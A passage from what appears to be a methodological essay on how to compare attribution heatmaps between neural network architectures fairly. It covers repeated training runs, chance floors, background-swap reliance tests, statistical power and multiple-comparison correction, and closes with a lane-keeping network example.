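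Arun and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their two chest X-ray architectures both ended in a 10 × 10 grid. They warn that a change in one cell can still alter a large part of the enlarged map. Averaging over several runs therefore matters for smooth heatmaps too.

All the maps need the same treatment of negative values, the same scaling and the same colours. Scores should come from the raw values, before any clipping for display. Klein and colleagues advise against saving maps at lower precision, because even going from 64-bit to 32-bit reduced some of them to all zeros.

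Each localisation score should be reported with its chance floor and the score of an untrained copy of the network. In an invented example, the masks cover 18% of each photograph on average, so the chance floor is 0.18. The trained networks score 0.53 for architecture A and 0.50 for B, and their untrained copies score 0.30 and 0.20. A's lead shrinks from 0.10 before training to 0.03 after it, so the lead is hardly evidence that A learned to find the object better. Subtracting the untrained scores gives only a rough guide, because the effects of architecture and training may not be additive.

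### Changing the photographs

If the claim is about reliance, the main test is to swap the background or the object and record how the correct class's lead over its nearest rival changes. A ratio makes networks with different confidence easier to compare:

$$Q=\frac{\text{average size of the change after swapping the background}}{\text{average size of the change after swapping the object}}$$

If $Q$ is 0.2 for one network and 0.5 for another, the second relies more on the background relative to the object. Swapping in another background of the same type again controls for traces of the editing.

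Several runs of each architecture also make it possible to test whether the localisation score carries information about reliance. It carries some if the runs whose heatmaps fall more on the object also have lower values of $Q$. Without this relation, a better localisation score shouldn't count as evidence of greater reliance, however clear the maps look.

### A worked example

The following scores are invented. A researcher trains five networks of architecture A and five of architecture B, and measures the energy pointing score of each on the same 1,000 photographs:

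| Architecture | Scores of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, 0.55, 0.49, 0.56, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.50, 0.47, 0.54, 0.51, 0.48 | 0.50 |

The variance between runs is 0.00075 for each architecture. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.00075}{5}+\frac{0.00075}{5}}\approx 0.017$$

and $t=0.03/0.017\approx1.7$, with 8 degrees of freedom. To pass at the 5% level, $t$ would have to exceed 2.31. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the data are compatible with no difference but also with a fairly large lead for A.

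Suppose the researcher had trained only one network of each type, and A scored 0.53 and B scored 0.50. If the difference between them varied from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard error over 1,000 photographs would be 0.008. The test statistic would be 3.8, far past the threshold. That result would be correct for those two networks, but B leads in 5 of the 25 possible pairings of an A run with a B run. A researcher who trained only A's third run and B's third run would find B ahead by 0.05, with an even larger test statistic.

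If the true difference is 0.03 and runs vary this much, a comparison would need about 14 runs of each architecture to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Larger differences need fewer runs.

The comparison pairs results by photograph because every network is given the same ones. Pairing the runs too makes sense only if they share something that affects the score, such as the same split of the training data. Using the same seed number doesn't by itself give two architectures the same starting weights. Pairing runs can also reduce statistical power. A sign-flip test randomly reverses the sign of each paired difference and measures how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With only five pairs, it can't give a two-sided $p$-value below 0.0625.

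Testing several methods and scores creates more chances for a false positive. Nishankar and colleagues used five metrics, and correcting for this raised the $p$-value for the faithfulness estimate from 0.011 to 0.055. *Playing the Network Backward* used Holm's correction, which is less strict. With three tests, Holm's correction compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. If the values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first passes, although all three would pass without correction.

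### When retraining isn't possible

Many researchers can only download trained networks. They can still choose photographs by a rule, use several attribution methods, bring the maps to a common grid, report chance floors and swap backgrounds. They can also make untrained copies by replacing the weights with random ones. The in-domain single-deletion score requires fine-tuning, which may be feasible when full training isn't. If they can't fine-tune, they can still delete single patches and warn readers that the altered images were unlike those the networks were trained on.

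Treating the photographs as the sample is legitimate here because the conclusion concerns only the downloaded networks. *Playing the Network Backward* reports intervals calculated this way. For the plain gradient on its vision transformer, 41.1% of the positive score fell inside the mask, with a 95% interval of 38.9% to 43.2%. The interval shows how much the result might change with other photographs, but not with another training run.

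If several public networks of each type are available, they can give some idea of the variation, though their recipes will differ. The wording has to match the evidence:

| Evidence | What it permits a researcher to write |
|---|---|
| A few selected pictures | "In these examples, the heatmaps look different." |
| One network of each type, photographs drawn by rule, several methods that agree | "On photographs like these, network A's heatmaps fall more on the object than network B's." |
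| The same two networks, with swapped objects and backgrounds | "Network A's output depends more on the object than network B's." |
| Several matched runs of each, scored on heatmaps only | "With this data and recipe, architecture A tends to produce heatmaps that fall more on the object." |
| Several matched runs of each, with swapped objects and backgrounds | "With this data and recipe, architecture A tends to rely more on the object." |
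| The same result with other datasets, sizes and recipes | "Architecture A tends to rely more on the object." |

The second and fourth rows apply only if the methods passed the faithfulness check on both networks. Otherwise, the sentence should name the methods. "Less noisy" should not be used as praise for a model in any row, because a network that relies entirely on the object can still produce a noisy heatmap.

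### The lane-keeping claim

Farsang and Grosu's comparison of liquid and standard recurrent networks already meets some of these conditions, because it uses matching convolutional heads and trains each type of network three times. But "more focused attention" could refer to the heatmap or to what determines the steering. If it refers to what determines the steering, the heatmaps need to come from a method that includes the recurrent neurons, which VisualBackProp ignores. Integrated Gradients or occlusion would include them if applied to the steering angle over a short sequence of frames.

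Before looking at any heatmap, the researchers would mark the road, its edges and the scenery on a random sample of frames, and decide which regions count as relevant in summer and in winter. They would replace the scenery throughout a sequence with scenery from another drive in the same season, and measure how much each network's steering changes. They would do the same after shifting the road markings. A network that relies on the road should respond strongly to the markings and weakly to the scenery. Driving in the simulator with altered scenery would show whether differences between the networks' responses affect safety.

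Nine types of network make 36 pairs, so a claim about which is best needs a strict correction for multiple comparisons. A claim that one liquid design attends better than the three standard gated networks needs only three comparisons, if it is made before seeing the results. But three runs of each network are probably too few. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so a test that reshuffles the runs between two networks can't give a two-sided $p$-value below 0.10.

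### Objections

Some comparisons will never isolate architecture, because a transformer may need more data or a different learning rate to reach the accuracy of a convolutional network, and a parameter may have a different function in each. But accuracy, at least, can be nearly equal, as it was for Klein and colleagues' three aerial-photograph networks. Researchers can also train several sizes of each architecture and check whether the heatmaps still differ wherever the accuracies overlap.

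It is often better to change less between networks, as Hesse and colleagues did when they removed only batch normalisation from a ResNet-50. Someone who thinks self-attention produces better-focused maps could replace the attention in one network with a convolution of similar size. If that is impossible, the researcher can still describe the difference as one between two complete systems, each with its own training.

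The other objection is computing time. The heatmaps themselves need fairly little. At the average speeds that Nishankar and colleagues measured on a single graphics processor, maps for 1,000 photographs from ten networks would take about 4 minutes with Grad-CAM, 80 minutes with Integrated Gradients, just under 2 hours with RISE and about 31 hours with occlusion. Swapping backgrounds requires only a few passes through each network per photograph.

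Training ten large networks is expensive, and for the largest models it is infeasible. Training smaller versions of both architectures on a smaller dataset can give a first answer, though it may not hold at full size. Fine-tuning from shared pretrained weights also takes less compute, but the runs will probably be more alike than runs trained from scratch, so the test may make the result look more certain than it is.

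It also makes sense to start with tests that need little compute. If two downloaded networks respond about equally to a swapped background, there is little reason to train ten more to explain a difference between their heatmaps. If they respond very differently, the researcher has a result worth reporting about those two networks, and a reason to train the additional networks needed to support a claim about architecture.
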